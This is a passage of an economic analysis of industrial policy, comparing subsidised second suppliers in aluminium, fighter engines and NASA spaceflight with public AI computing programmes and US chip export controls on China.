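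The 1955 figures come from the same court's 1957 ruling in *United States v. Aluminum Company of America*, which also describes a second round of support during the Korean War. Companies could write off most of the cost of a new smelter against tax within five years, and the government promised to buy up to five years' output if they couldn't sell it elsewhere. All three producers agreed to add yearly capacity, Alcoa by 410 million pounds, Reynolds by 360 million and Kaiser by 456 million. Alcoa made half of the country's aluminium but received only a third of the subsidised capacity, so the programme reduced its share even though it was open to the market leader.

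Having three producers did not guarantee vigorous competition. Smith suggests that prices may have been higher than they would otherwise have been, because Alcoa had to shelter less efficient rivals. *Mergers and acquisitions* (2024), a chapter in a history of the industry, describes how Alcoa, Reynolds, Kaiser and three foreign companies built capacity ahead of demand after the war, which made it hard for anyone else to enter. In 1950 the district judge refused to break up Alcoa but would not declare that competition had been restored.

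### A second engine for American fighters

In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only maker of the F100, the engine in the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engine wore out quickly and could stall so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. The Air Force also had to renegotiate its contract after the Navy cancelled its order, which added $522 million to the cost, according to Rodriguez (2025), in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. Pratt was reluctant to fix the faults without more money, so Congress and the military paid General Electric (GE) to develop a rival engine, the F110. This cost $376 million, according to Bolkcom (2009), in *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*. The Pentagon spent more, another $600 million, on improving Pratt's engine.

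In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt. Pratt had set a much higher price for anything less than the whole order, but the Air Force paid the higher price to keep both companies competing. It also bought only one year's engines at a time. GE's share of the yearly order fell from 75% in 1985 to 36% in 1990, and over those six years GE sold 795 engines and Pratt sold 769.

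Drewes (1987), in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, reports that once Pratt had a rival, it cut its prices, offered improvements earlier than the Air Force had expected, and later made its warranties much cheaper.

The government's savings are harder to establish. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reports savings for the first four years of nearly 30% on purchases, 16% on operation and support, and 21% over the engines' whole life. These figures compare actual costs with the programme's baseline estimate, which may have been too high. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, found smaller savings of 18% compared with Pratt's original engine and 11% compared with its improved one. Pratt said there was no evidence of any saving. The Air Force had predicted savings of $3 billion over 20 years, but Drewes notes that the prediction assumed 250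 aircraft a year when the budget allowed for fewer than 160.

The answer depends on maintenance, as a rough calculation shows. Pratt's first 3,000 or so engines had cost over $3 million each. At that price, the 1,564 engines bought from 1985 to 1990 would have cost about $5 billion. A saving of 11% to 18% would be $0.6–0.9 billion, a little less than the $976 million spent on developing and improving the two engines. Lower maintenance costs and later orders could have made up the difference, and some of the money for Pratt's engine would have been needed anyway.

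The competition was mainly meant to produce better engines and more responsive suppliers, and specialists agree more about those benefits. Rodriguez credits it with leaving the country two suppliers of very reliable engines. Bolkcom counts only two times between 1990 and early 2009 when engine faults grounded a whole Air Force fleet. But that count covers all engine types, and better design tools improved reliability everywhere.

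The form of competition mattered too. When the Navy wanted a second source for another GE engine, the F404, it hired Pratt to build copies of GE's design. Officials told GAO that this made the companies somewhat more responsive but helped less than the F-16 contest, because neither company had to produce a better engine.

From 1996 Congress pressed for a second engine for the F-35, a new fighter. By 2007 the Pentagon wanted to cancel it, and three official studies reached different conclusions about how much competition would have to save to repay the cost:

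| Study | Savings needed to break even |
|---|---|
| GAO | 10.3% to 12.3% |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | 18% |
| The Pentagon's cost analysts | 25.6% |

GAO's lower figure is based on one company winning 70% of the orders. An even split costs more because each company learns less from production. GAO also left out government money for fixing faults during the engine's life, since it expected competing companies to pay for this themselves. The Institute for Defense Analyses included that money because both F-16 engines had needed it despite competing. If competition on the F-35 saved as much as the institute estimated for the F-16, the second engine would pay for itself on GAO's figures, at best break even on the institute's, and lose money on the Pentagon's. Congress stopped funding the second engine in 2011, which left Pratt as the F-35's only engine supplier.

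### NASA's cargo and crew contracts

NASA also paid for two suppliers to carry cargo to the International Space Station, and later for two to carry astronauts. In 2006 it agreed to share the cost of developing cargo systems with SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. Rocketplane Kistler couldn't raise enough private money, so NASA replaced it with Orbital Sciences. In 2008 NASA bought 12 flights from SpaceX, which was close to bankruptcy, for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion.

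In 2014 NASA signed contracts for crew flights worth up to $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's capsule developed thruster faults and helium leaks on its first crewed test in 2024. NASA brought it back empty, and the two astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Boeing, which had agreed to a fixed price, has lost more than $2 billion on the programme. In November 2025 NASA cut its commitment to Boeing from six flights to four and decided that the next would carry only cargo. By the start of 2026, SpaceX had flown every regular crew rotation under the programme.

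The cargo programme still nominally has two suppliers, but Orbital's successor, Northrop Grumman, lost its rocket because the rocket depended on Russian engines and a Ukrainian-built first stage. Since 2024 Northrop's cargo ships have flown on SpaceX's Falcon 9. SpaceX launched about 165 Falcon rockets in 2025, roughly half of the world's orbital launches and over nine-tenths of those from the United States. Most of these Falcon launches carried SpaceX's own Starlink satellites.

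NASA's contracts helped SpaceX survive, but its later dominance owes more to reusable boosters and to Starlink, which gave it enough launches to spread its costs. The contracts did add competition at first. Before SpaceX, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin was the only supplier of large American military launches, and after the space shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had to buy seats for its astronauts from Russia.

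Paying two companies gave NASA a working system, but not two equal suppliers. Choosing one supplier would probably have done worse. In 2014 Boeing had far more experience of human spaceflight than SpaceX, so a cautious official with money for one contract could easily have picked Boeing. NASA would then have had no American spacecraft to take astronauts to the International Space Station for years.

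### Spreading subsidies across Chinese firms

In *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2012), Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues examined whether it matters how governments divide subsidies within an industry. In their model, two firms can enter the same fast-growing industry or avoid competing by choosing different ones. If a government draws both into the same industry, each has to innovate to stay ahead. They have less incentive to innovate if they collude. For example, if an innovation cuts costs by a fifth and colluding firms can charge 25% above cost, firms certain to collude are half as likely to innovate as firms certain to compete.

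The economists tested this on Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, using over a million yearly observations of private domestic firms. They measured the spread of subsidies with a version of the HHI that uses each firm's share of its industry's subsidies instead of its share of sales. If ten firms receive equal amounts, the inverse of the index is 10. If one firm receives 91% and nine receive 1% each, the inverse is only about 1.2. They left each firm's own subsidy out of the index calculated for it, so that a firm's success in attracting money could not create the result. They also compared each firm with itself over time.

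When the spread of subsidies was one standard deviation greater, productivity was 1.4 percentage points higher. Tax holidays gave about the same result, and the two combined gave 1.7 points. Chinese manufacturing productivity was growing by about 5% a year, so the combined effect equals about a third of one year's growth. To check whether the exit of weak firms explained the result, the economists repeated the test on new and surviving firms, and the estimate for subsidies rose to 1.6 points. Subsidies also raised productivity more in industries where firms already competed hard, measured by how little profit they made above their costs.

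Subsidies tend to be more widely spread in industries with many firms, so part of the effect may come from having many rivals rather than from how officials divided the money. The economists controlled for competition, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The effect they estimated was on productivity, so their results can't show whether spreading subsidies kept more firms in the market.

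### Conditions for success

Aluminium, fighter engines and space transport had some conditions in common, but only one was fully present in all three.

| Condition | Aluminium | Fighter engines | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several recipients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help for rivals, not the leader | Yes in 1946, no in the 1950s | No, Pratt received more than GE | Partly, since Boeing won the larger crew contract |
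| A powerful buyer | Only from 1950 | Yes | Yes |
| Assets that can be sold separately | Yes | No | No |
| An end date | Yes | Yearly contests until 1994 | A set number of flights |

Funding several firms protects against choosing badly, as it did with NASA's crew contracts, but it doesn't ensure that the extra firms will last. Some of China's subsidised shipyards, for example, later closed.

Helping new competitors enter a market works only if the help covers what keeps them out. In the early 1950s two small American companies tried to enter the aluminium industry with projects costing about $85 million each. Apex, with a net worth of $4.3 million, withdrew because it couldn't make a profit at the price the government offered. Wheland, worth $3.1 million, had a tax concession and the offer of a purchase contract, but the contract included no loan guarantee and the company couldn't raise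 the money. Harvey, worth just under $25 million, got the right to a loan guarantee and went on to plan a smelter for 1958. Airbus also relied on government loans to enter its market.

A powerful buyer can sustain a second supplier only while it wants one. In the 1980s the Air Force was unhappy with Pratt and willing to pay for an alternative. For the F-35, the Pentagon was satisfied with Pratt's engine and wanted the money for other things. Congress could overrule the Pentagon each year, but a programme the customer kept trying to cancel was unlikely to last.

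Separate assets make it possible to set up a competitor quickly, but the result depends heavily on who buys them and what they include. Officials steered the aluminium plants away from Alcoa, whereas Bombardier's C Series went to Airbus, one of the two companies it was meant to challenge. Kaiser also received plants for every step from alumina to rolled metal, while the new owner of the Mountain Pass rare earth mine had to send much of its ore concentrate to China for separation.

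An end date stops support from becoming permanent, but it can also favour the firms that applied first. In September 1955 the US government closed its aluminium programme because planned capacity had met the programme's targets. Revere, a metal manufacturer worth $74 million, had applied the month before for tax relief on a new smelter and alumina works, and officials rejected the application. The company said it would now have to compete with producers that had all received such help. Revere was still studying whether to enter the industry when a court described its position in 1957.

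## Who controls frontier AI, and is public money changing that?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 a few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models, and several Chinese companies are close behind. Governments in Europe and Asia are spending billions to add their own suppliers. This money has already helped produce some capable models and will probably pay for large new computing centres, but most of the chips still come from the same chipmakers.

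### The leading firms and their closest followers

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). All fifty top-ranked models also come from those two countries.

The leading American companies mostly keep their models' trained parameters secret and sell access over the internet. Many Chinese companies instead release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these trail the leading closed models by some months, but the gap depends on the task.

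In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of the leading closed models. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers such as Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24%. But it never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

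The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the same capability. Kimi K3's overall score is also based on a single set of 41 tasks. Still, the results suggest that buyers have fewer suppliers to choose from for very hard tasks than for easy ones.

### Concentration at each layer

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, often in data centres rented from cloud companies. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of DRAM that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging to join the two. The most advanced lithography machines print the processor's finest circuits. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration by firm at each layer of this supply chain, using figures available in July 2026. The last column converts each HHI into the equivalent number of equal-sized firms.

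| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Largest firm 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Three firms 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest firm 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Only the first two layers have an HHI below 1,800, the US threshold for high concentration. Akimitsu gives no HHI for AI chips themselves, but Nvidia supplies about 86% of them, which alone implies an HHI of at least about 7,400.

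Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the layer with the most competition. Competition authorities can block a merger between two model makers, but they can't order a second company to make the most advanced lithography machines. Changing the less competitive layers would take industrial policy. The figures for chips, packaging and lithography support this argument well, but the low figure for models is much less reliable.

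### Why the market for models looks so competitive

Akimitsu's usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. It leaves out people who use a chatbot directly and businesses that buy from the model's maker. Developers who choose a routing service probably switch between models more readily than other customers do. Chinese developers' models had about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, but that share may reflect the choices of price-conscious programmers more than those of the whole market.

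Measuring concentration by usage also gives cheap and expensive work equal weight. Suppose ten companies each handle a tenth of all requests, so the HHI by usage is 1,000. Eight of them charge $1 for a given amount of work, and the two with the strongest models charge $15. Those two receive 79% of the revenue, and the HHI by revenue is about 3,170. If only those two can do the hardest tasks, and they split them equally, the HHI for that work is 5,000.

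Akimitsu also measures concentration by counting the models each organisation released in 2025. This gives an HHI of about 490, the same as if about 20 developers had released equal numbers of models. But the count gives equal weight to all 164 models that the underlying database lists as "frontier" for that year, and few of them can have been among the strongest in the world.

Concentration by country is much higher. Chinese organisations released 79 of those 164 models and American ones 68, which implies an HHI of at least 4,000. Akimitsu's figure for 2026 is 5,539, but it covers only 23 models released by July.

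AI companies with different names can also be linked by ownership. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. These investors are also the three largest cloud companies, so some of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing goes to their own shareholders.

### How AI resembles chips and aircraft, and how it differs

Like a new airliner, a leading AI model has a high fixed cost. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion. In the economic model of entry, the number of firms stays level only if demand grows as fast as the fixed cost.

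AI also fits Sutton's theory of research races, because companies can win customers by spending more on training. Akimitsu cites other economists who argue that the industry structurally tends towards concentration because it uses computing, data and skilled staff on a large scale.

The biggest difference is how quickly others catch up. Improvements in algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a leading model. Sixteen months later, a follower could match it for about $250 million, even without cheaper hardware. But if frontier costs kept growing 3.5 times a year, a new leading model would cost about $5.3 billion by then.

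That growth may be slowing, because electricity, capital and data are becoming harder to get. If it slowed a lot, more companies could afford to compete at the frontier.

Quick imitation also gives the leader little time to recover its costs, so frontier companies depend on investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski think a frontier company that ran out of money would probably be bought rather than close. If investors lost confidence, the industry could therefore become more concentrated, much as the DRAM industry did when price collapses drove companies to merge or leave.

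Open-weight models are also cheap to distribute. A new memory chip maker needs a factory, but anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model. That gives users some protection if the original developer fails or withdraws its service. They still need chips, so open-weight models reduce their dependence on model makers more than on Nvidia and TSMC.

### The size of public programmes

Even before 2026, governments had reasons to want their own AI. They gained another in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two strongest models worldwide. The public programmes differ enormously in scale.

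| Project | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One team in South Korea's national contest | About 1,000 | In use |
| South Korea's frontier project | 10,000 | Planned for 2027 |
| India's shared pool | About 38,000 | Available by late 2025 |
| One European gigafactory | At least 100,000 | Bidding opened in July 2026 |
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a private American site | About 550,000 | In use |

The chips come from different generations, so these numbers are only a rough guide to computing power. India's pool is also shared among many users, while a company can devote a large part of its own site to one model.

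### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union funds 19 "AI factories", computing centres attached to its public supercomputers. One of these supercomputers, JUPITER, was among the world's ten most powerful in November 2026, and another of the same class should arrive in 2027, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys the machines. The factories give European researchers and companies access to computing, but they are too small to train models that rival the best American ones.

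In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories". The aim is to train frontier models without depending on the United States, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). Each site would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre in the EU today, and together they would more than double the bloc's AI computing power.

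The EU and its member states would provide €10 billion of the roughly €30 billion gigafactory plan, and private investors €20 billion. Only about €1 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened. At $3–5 billion for each cluster of 100,000 chips, seven sites would cost $21–35 billion, so the total is realistic if the money arrives. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC AI Factories Calls* (2026), a notice for a November 4 webinar, still described the gigafactories as future projects.

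If European companies own the sites, the cloud layer will gain new suppliers. Whether the model layer also gains suppliers depends on who uses the computers. A gigafactory could rent its chips to several European developers, or rent all of them to the American companies that already lead. Industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States, so the sites may struggle to compete on price without public support.

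### South Korea's contest

South Korea began a contest in 2025 to build national AI models that could reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best. The government gave teams access to chips and eliminated some at each stage. It started with five teams, dropped those led by Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, and then added a startup, Motif, to fill a vacant place.

The ministry then eliminated Motif in August, although Motif's model scored highest of the four on an international benchmark (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The model ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. The three survivors were LG AI Research, part of a large conglomerate; SK Telecom, a telephone company; and Upstage, another startup.

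The benchmark on which Motif led counted for 25 of the 100 points. Motif scored 11.9, compared with an average of 9.48. The other 75 points came from a Korean benchmark, outside experts, startup executives and members of the public. LG and SK Telecom each came first in two of these categories, and Upstage came first in none (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

The ministry said that Motif did less well on how usable its model was and how widely people could apply it. Both criteria are reasonable for a publicly funded model, but they favour companies that already have many customers. Officials praised SK Telecom, for example, for its large commercial deployments. Upstage survived, however, so the scoring did not simply reward size.

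Epoch AI listed all four models in the contest's second round as notable, and the ministry says the gap with the world's best has narrowed. South Korea has therefore added several capable developers to the world market, even though the contest's rules will leave only two with full support. Motif still has its model and may find other funding.

The competition also put the companies it eliminated at a disadvantage. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, acknowledged that elimination carried a stigma. A company that a government has publicly rejected may find it harder to attract customers and investors than if it had never entered.

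### India and the United States

In March 2024, India's government approved 103.7 billion rupees, then about $1.25 billion, for a five-year AI programme. Part of the money pays up to 40% of the computing bills of eligible Indian startups, universities and public bodies when they use chips provided by approved cloud companies. Most of these providers are Indian, so the subsidy supports local competitors to the three American cloud companies.

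The programme has also given large amounts of computing power to a few model developers. One of them, Sarvam, trains models on Indian languages, which health and education services use. Woodward and Rogoyski say India aims to build useful applications rather than match the leading companies. By that standard the policy has had some success, but Indian companies still depend on foreign chips.

The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, giving academic researchers access to computing, data and models they could not otherwise afford. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full programme. The pilot was much smaller and relied partly on donations, including $30 million in technology from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft.

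These contributions are generous, but they also train researchers to use the donors' products. The programme helps universities study AI independently, and some of their students may later start companies. It was never meant to create a rival to the leading laboratories and is too small to do so.

### How much of the money reaches the same suppliers

Servers make up about 60% of the lifetime cost of a very large AI data centre, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Akimitsu cites. If that held for Europe's gigafactories, about €18 billion of the €30 billion would go on servers, mostly filled with American chips.

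South Korea's frontier project, due to start in 2027, allocates 3.9 trillion of its 4.7 trillion won in public money to 10,000 Nvidia chips. That is about $290,000 a chip, six to ten times the cost per chip of a large cluster by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, so the sum probably covers much more than the chips.

The pattern extends to other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which about 70% of projects have a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed $148 billion to AI since early 2024 and has produced its own open-weight models, but it accepted American conditions on its chips and limits on cooperation with China.

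This spending doesn't necessarily make the chip market much more concentrated. If public programmes added 5% to world demand for AI chips and bought only from Nvidia, Nvidia's share would rise from 86% to just under 87%. The effect on rivals could be larger if the programmes also train a generation of engineers to use only Nvidia's software. A few public buyers are trying alternatives to Nvidia. Upstage, for example, works with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer.

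A country can use American chips and still achieve the main aim of these policies, which is to have its own models and data centres. A working data centre is also less exposed to a foreign government than a subscription to a foreign model, because its chips keep running if new supplies stop. But newer chips make them uncompetitive within a few years, so the country depends on foreign suppliers again with each generation.

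### Proposals for a single state-backed project

Some governments and researchers have concluded that spreading money over several teams can't produce a frontier model. South Korea, the clearest example, announced in October 2026 that its new frontier project would pool resources instead of having companies compete for them. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the government will buy shares rather than give grants, so that the public can share any returns, and that private investors must match the government's money.

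The officials' argument is about scale. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) reports that the ministry asked companies and experts whether giving each team more chips would close the gap, and they agreed that it had to concentrate resources. Ryu considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. The goal is to come close to the best Chinese open-weight models.

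In parliament, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha objected to the plan, putting its total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors. He warned that a company with that much capital could amount to a monopoly granted as a favour to a particular group. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the ministry had first meant to give the work to the contest's two winners, but changed to an open call and share purchases because giving each company 10,000 chips instead of 1,000 would look like favouritism. He also said the government had not decided whether to create a single company, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026).

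The older contest is meant to continue alongside the frontier project, but shift towards models for particular industries. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt that this will work. One, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds. The state would then have paid to create several suppliers and also for the one that took their customers. South Korea can afford both for now. Its 2027 budget includes about $16 billion for AI, chips and data centres (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*).

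*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training runs. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow in stages, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join.

Belfield argues for a joint project partly because of cost. If past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. A joint project would also avoid paying several times for similar models. Belfield argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by technology companies or by one state. Guarding a few sites is easier than guarding many, and no AI company in 2024 met the security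 level needed to keep out criminal gangs.

Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if progress stopped depending mainly on more computing power. Private investors have also invested more than he might have expected. American private investment in AI reached $286 billion in 2025, so companies may not need a government to finance the next generation of models.

Other industries give reasons for caution about a single AI project. NASA got a working spacecraft because it paid two companies and the less experienced one succeeded. A single AI project would have no such backup, and officials could not compare its results with a rival's. Its government owners would also regulate it and buy from it, as the US government now does with Intel. If it absorbed the other projects, that would be hard to reverse, because the engineers and know-how would all be in one organisation.

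A single project might not end the race between countries either. If the United States and its allies joined together while China continued alone, two rivals would remain, each with more resources and perhaps more reason to hurry. The project would remove that pressure only if Belfield's last stage, agreement with adversaries, succeeded.

The effect on world concentration depends on which developers join. If three Korean developers with 1% of the world market each merged, the HHI would rise by only six points, and the merged firm might become a stronger challenger. If four leading companies with 20% each merged, the HHI would rise by 4,800 points. South Korea's plan could therefore reduce competition at home while increasing it abroad. A project that absorbed the American leaders would leave most of the world's buyers with one main supplier.

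## What have export controls done to who controls AI?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, and for 18 days in June 2026 it restricted two American AI models as well. The chip controls have left Chinese companies with far less computing power than their American rivals. They also helped Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, win customers that might otherwise have chosen Nvidia. The order on AI models immediately increased the US government's control over frontier AI. It also led other governments to promise to build more AI of their own, but most of it has yet to be built.

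### The chip controls and their reversals

Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) records that from October 2022 exporters needed licences to sell China certain advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that Washington cut off the chips that frontier AI needs, then the software and machines for making them, then the components of those machines, so that China could not respond to each ban by making the banned product itself.

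| Date | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Deny China computing power with military uses |
| October 2023 | Tighter rules | Close loopholes |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries | Favour 18 close allies and limit computing power elsewhere |
| May 2025 | End of plans to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Answer protests from industry and allies |
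| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Allow some sales in return for payment |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Stop Chinese companies renting what they can't buy |

The sharpest reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January. Until then, officials had refused licences by default. The law firm Baker McKenzie links the easier review to a 25% tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States.

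The November 2026 rule covers rented computing power. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could still use them over the internet in another country's data centre. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments this way. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is fewer chips than South Korea lends one team in its national AI contest. Data centres that already provide more than this have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

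Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The rule is meant to restrain China, but it also favours the American companies that already lead the cloud market.

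### How much computing power China has

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that four buildings there could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They identified the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the buildings could shed. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside the three buildings that were running.

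The table converts their results and some related figures into the equivalent number of H100 chips, a common unit of AI computing power. Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each have about two and a half times as much as an H100.

| Computing power | Equivalent in H100 chips | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, autumn 2026 | 81,000 | Estimate, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000 |
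| Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee | About 1.1 million | Estimate |
| All Huawei 910C chips sold by March 2026 | About 690,000 | Calculated from estimated sales |
| Foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely, 2026 | About 1 million | Estimate |
| The same, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | Forecast made before the November rule |

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or between 3% and 12% given the range. All the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would provide only about 60% of Colossus 2's capacity. If the figures for remote use from a South China Morning Post report, summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), are right, Chinese companies use about 12 times as much computing power in foreign data centres as Huawei has at Horinger.

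### Have the controls held Chinese labs back?

The gap in computing power is well documented, and the controls explain much of it. They keep Huawei from using the most advanced chipmaking equipment and limit its supply of high-bandwidth memory. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A longer study by Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028.

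Without the controls, Huawei would probably still have trailed Nvidia, which had a long head start, but Chinese labs could have bought Nvidia's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those sales may never happen, but the forecast suggests that the ban has a large effect.

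Chinese models have trailed American ones by months, much less than the gap in computing power would suggest. If algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a lab with a fourteenth of its rival's computing power would take about two and a half years to match it. In the British and American hacking tests of July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

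Part of the explanation is that no company devotes a site like Colossus 2 to a single model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, writes that Chinese labs have also been helped by smuggled Nvidia chips, rented ones and distillation, which here means training their models on the answers of American ones. In November 2026 Washington and the American labs acted against all three.

Forecasts of the controls' effect on China are gloomy. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to Nvidia chips. Moonshot has reason to stress the harm, since the rule is still open for public comment. Its forecast also depends on strict enforcement,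 and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) described a grey market in chips growing faster than regulators could contain it.

### Did the controls create a protected market for Huawei?

In Baldwin and Krugman's simulation of the memory chip industry, a closed home market gave Japanese firms enough sales to lower their costs. Critics of the American export controls expect the same for Huawei. The United States kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, which left Huawei's customers there with few alternatives.

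Huawei has gained from this, but China's government closed part of the market itself. It barred the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for Chinese customers, and told local companies to prioritize Huawei's chips, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*. Some experts saw this as a tactic to obtain better chips. But when the United States allowed H200 sales in January 2026, White House adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting that chip too (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). China had long wanted its own chip industry, so Huawei would probably have had some protection anyway. The American controls made that protection much easier for Chinese labs to accept, because the chips they gave up were no longer Nvidia's best.

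The evidence that Chinese labs have switched from Nvidia to Chinese chips is strongest for running models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in December 2026. DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run models on Ascend chips, which could help other companies stop using Nvidia's software.

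Training a leading model is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, wrote more cautiously that Chinese chips were beginning to power training runs.

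The controls may also have pushed Chinese labs to need less computing power. Brookings, an American think tank, attributes their focus on efficiency partly to limited access to computing and capital, and partly to Beijing's own priorities. Similarly, Alfaro and colleagues found that after China restricted rare earths, manufacturers abroad invented ways to use less of them. Their study could compare exposed industries with others, but the same comparison isn't possible for China's labs, which all faced the same controls. American labs, which faced no ban, also made their algorithms much more efficient in these years, so some of the Chinese gains would have come anyway.

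The link between export controls and open weights is weaker still. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American companies such as Meta pioneered the release of open-weight models before Chinese companies took the lead. A lab short of chips has a reason to publish its model, because customers then supply the computers to run it. But it may equally publish because foreign customers don't want to send their data to China.

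### The number of Chinese labs and Nvidia's position

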